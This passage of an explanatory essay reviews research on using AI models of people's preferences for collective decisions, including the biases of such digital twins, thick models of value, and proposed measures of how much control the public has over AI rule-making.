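The twins were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate people. If the twins vote, this difference can reverse a result. Suppose a town has 50 richer and 50 poorer residents, and 15 of the richer and 40 of the poorer want a new bus route, a majority of 55 to 45. If the twins are right about 90 percent of the richer residents and 60 percent of the poorer ones, we should expect about 17 votes for the route from the richer residents' twins and 28 from the poorer residents' twins. The route would lose by 55 to 45, even though each resident's twin has one vote.

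Models can also misrepresent whole groups. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared language models with 3,200 people of 16 demographic identities. When told to answer as a member of a group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group thinks than to what its members say. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that people over 65 and widowed people were among the groups worst reflected in the opinions that models express by default.

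Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results with models based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On a standard social survey, the models matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 percent of their answers, their model gets about 68 percent right. The gap between this result and Peng and colleagues' is smaller than it looks, because the two teams measured different things. If 70 percent of people give the same answer to a question, a model that gives everyone that answer is right 70 percent of the time, even though it can't tell one person from another.

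Hidalgo has tested part of his plan for software agents. With Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi (2024), he trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies taken from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. The models predicted people's other choices more accurately than the assumption that everyone supports all of their candidate's policies. Adding the models' predictions to answers from a sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone. For now, filling gaps in a survey seems a more realistic use of these models than casting a person's vote.

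Researchers were able to check the predictions in all of these studies against real answers, but nobody can check a prediction of what people would want after unlimited reflection. Researchers could test a modest version of the idea by giving a model people's answers from before a deliberative poll and having it predict their answers afterwards. Success would support only short extrapolations that a person can confirm by thinking the matter through.

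### Modelling reasons and values

Preferences may be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a preference ranking mixes what people care about with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who scrolls through social media all evening has revealed a preference for scrolling, though they may have been looking for friendship. A ranking also omits reasons. If one group puts free speech above the removal of harmful posts and another does the opposite, the rankings make this look like a difference of taste. But the first group may have an argument about truth-seeking and the second an argument about human dignity, and each could answer the other's.

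Edelman and colleagues argue that correcting preferences for missing information isn't enough to work out what people would want on reflection, because a preference ranking doesn't specify what counts as full information or which choices to disregard as addiction. Anyone who makes the correction has to bring in values from outside the ranking. They propose modelling those values openly with "thick models of value", which record what someone cares about, why, and how it connects to their other values. An AI that gives health advice might then learn that a user cares about vitality and joy, and stop trying to maximise their lifespan.

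This is a good argument for asking people about their reasons, especially when an AI faces situations that nobody has voted on. But someone still has to decide what qualifies as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate from fads and addictions. A small religious group's central commitment might fail this test. Reasons can also be harder to combine than conclusions, as in Kornhauser and Sager's abortion example.

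Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, would probably say the difficulty is unavoidable. They argue that combining society's views can't replace deeper moral commitments and only moves them, often to places where they are hard to see.

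### Measuring the public's control over AI

If designers have to make moral choices, members of the public may at least want to know how far an AI system responds to their views. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating the whole system as a voting rule. It takes a question and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and returns one output. Researchers could then count how often it breaks the conditions that social choice theorists apply to voting rules.

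One of their examples is a chatbot that advises school pupils on university courses, with ten stakeholders, including universities, parents and education officials. To test whether taking part ever harms a stakeholder, researchers would remove one stakeholder's preferences, ask the question again, and see whether that stakeholder prefers the new answer. With 1,000 questions, this gives 10,000 comparisons. If the stakeholder did better by staying out in 300 of them, the violation rate would be 3 percent. Researchers could also compare the chatbot's normal answer with the one it gives without any preferences. If everyone prefers the answer without preferences, something has gone wrong.

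A chatbot that ignored everybody would pass both tests, since its answers would never depend on anyone's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues recognize this problem with the anonymity condition, which such a chatbot also satisfies, and they want conditions that guarantee people real influence. Nobody can ask every stakeholder about thousands of answers, so they would let methods such as reward models estimate which answer each stakeholder prefers. Errors in those estimates could also distort the measurement. They haven't yet tried their framework on a real system.

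*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much power an organisation has handed over. It uses the example of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after a public process has advised it |
| 2 | A public process, but the company can amend or veto the rules by a procedure fixed in advance |
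| 3 | A public process, and its decision is binding |
| 4 | As in level 3, and the process starts automatically under set conditions |
| 5 | As in level 4, and the public also controls when and how such processes run |

Anthropic's experiment with publicly written rules seems to belong at level 1, since it informed the company without binding it. Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better, because a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants could bind a company to a bad decision. They therefore assess the quality of the process separately.

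A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A company at level 0 could build a system that follows everyone's stated preferences closely, but the company could change that at any time. A binding public vote could produce rules that the system then fails to follow. Yudkowsky's AI might do well on responsiveness, if we counted people's extrapolated wishes as their preferences, but it would begin at level 0 because its programmers would choose the starting rules and no one else would vote until people's decisions had caught up with their volitions.
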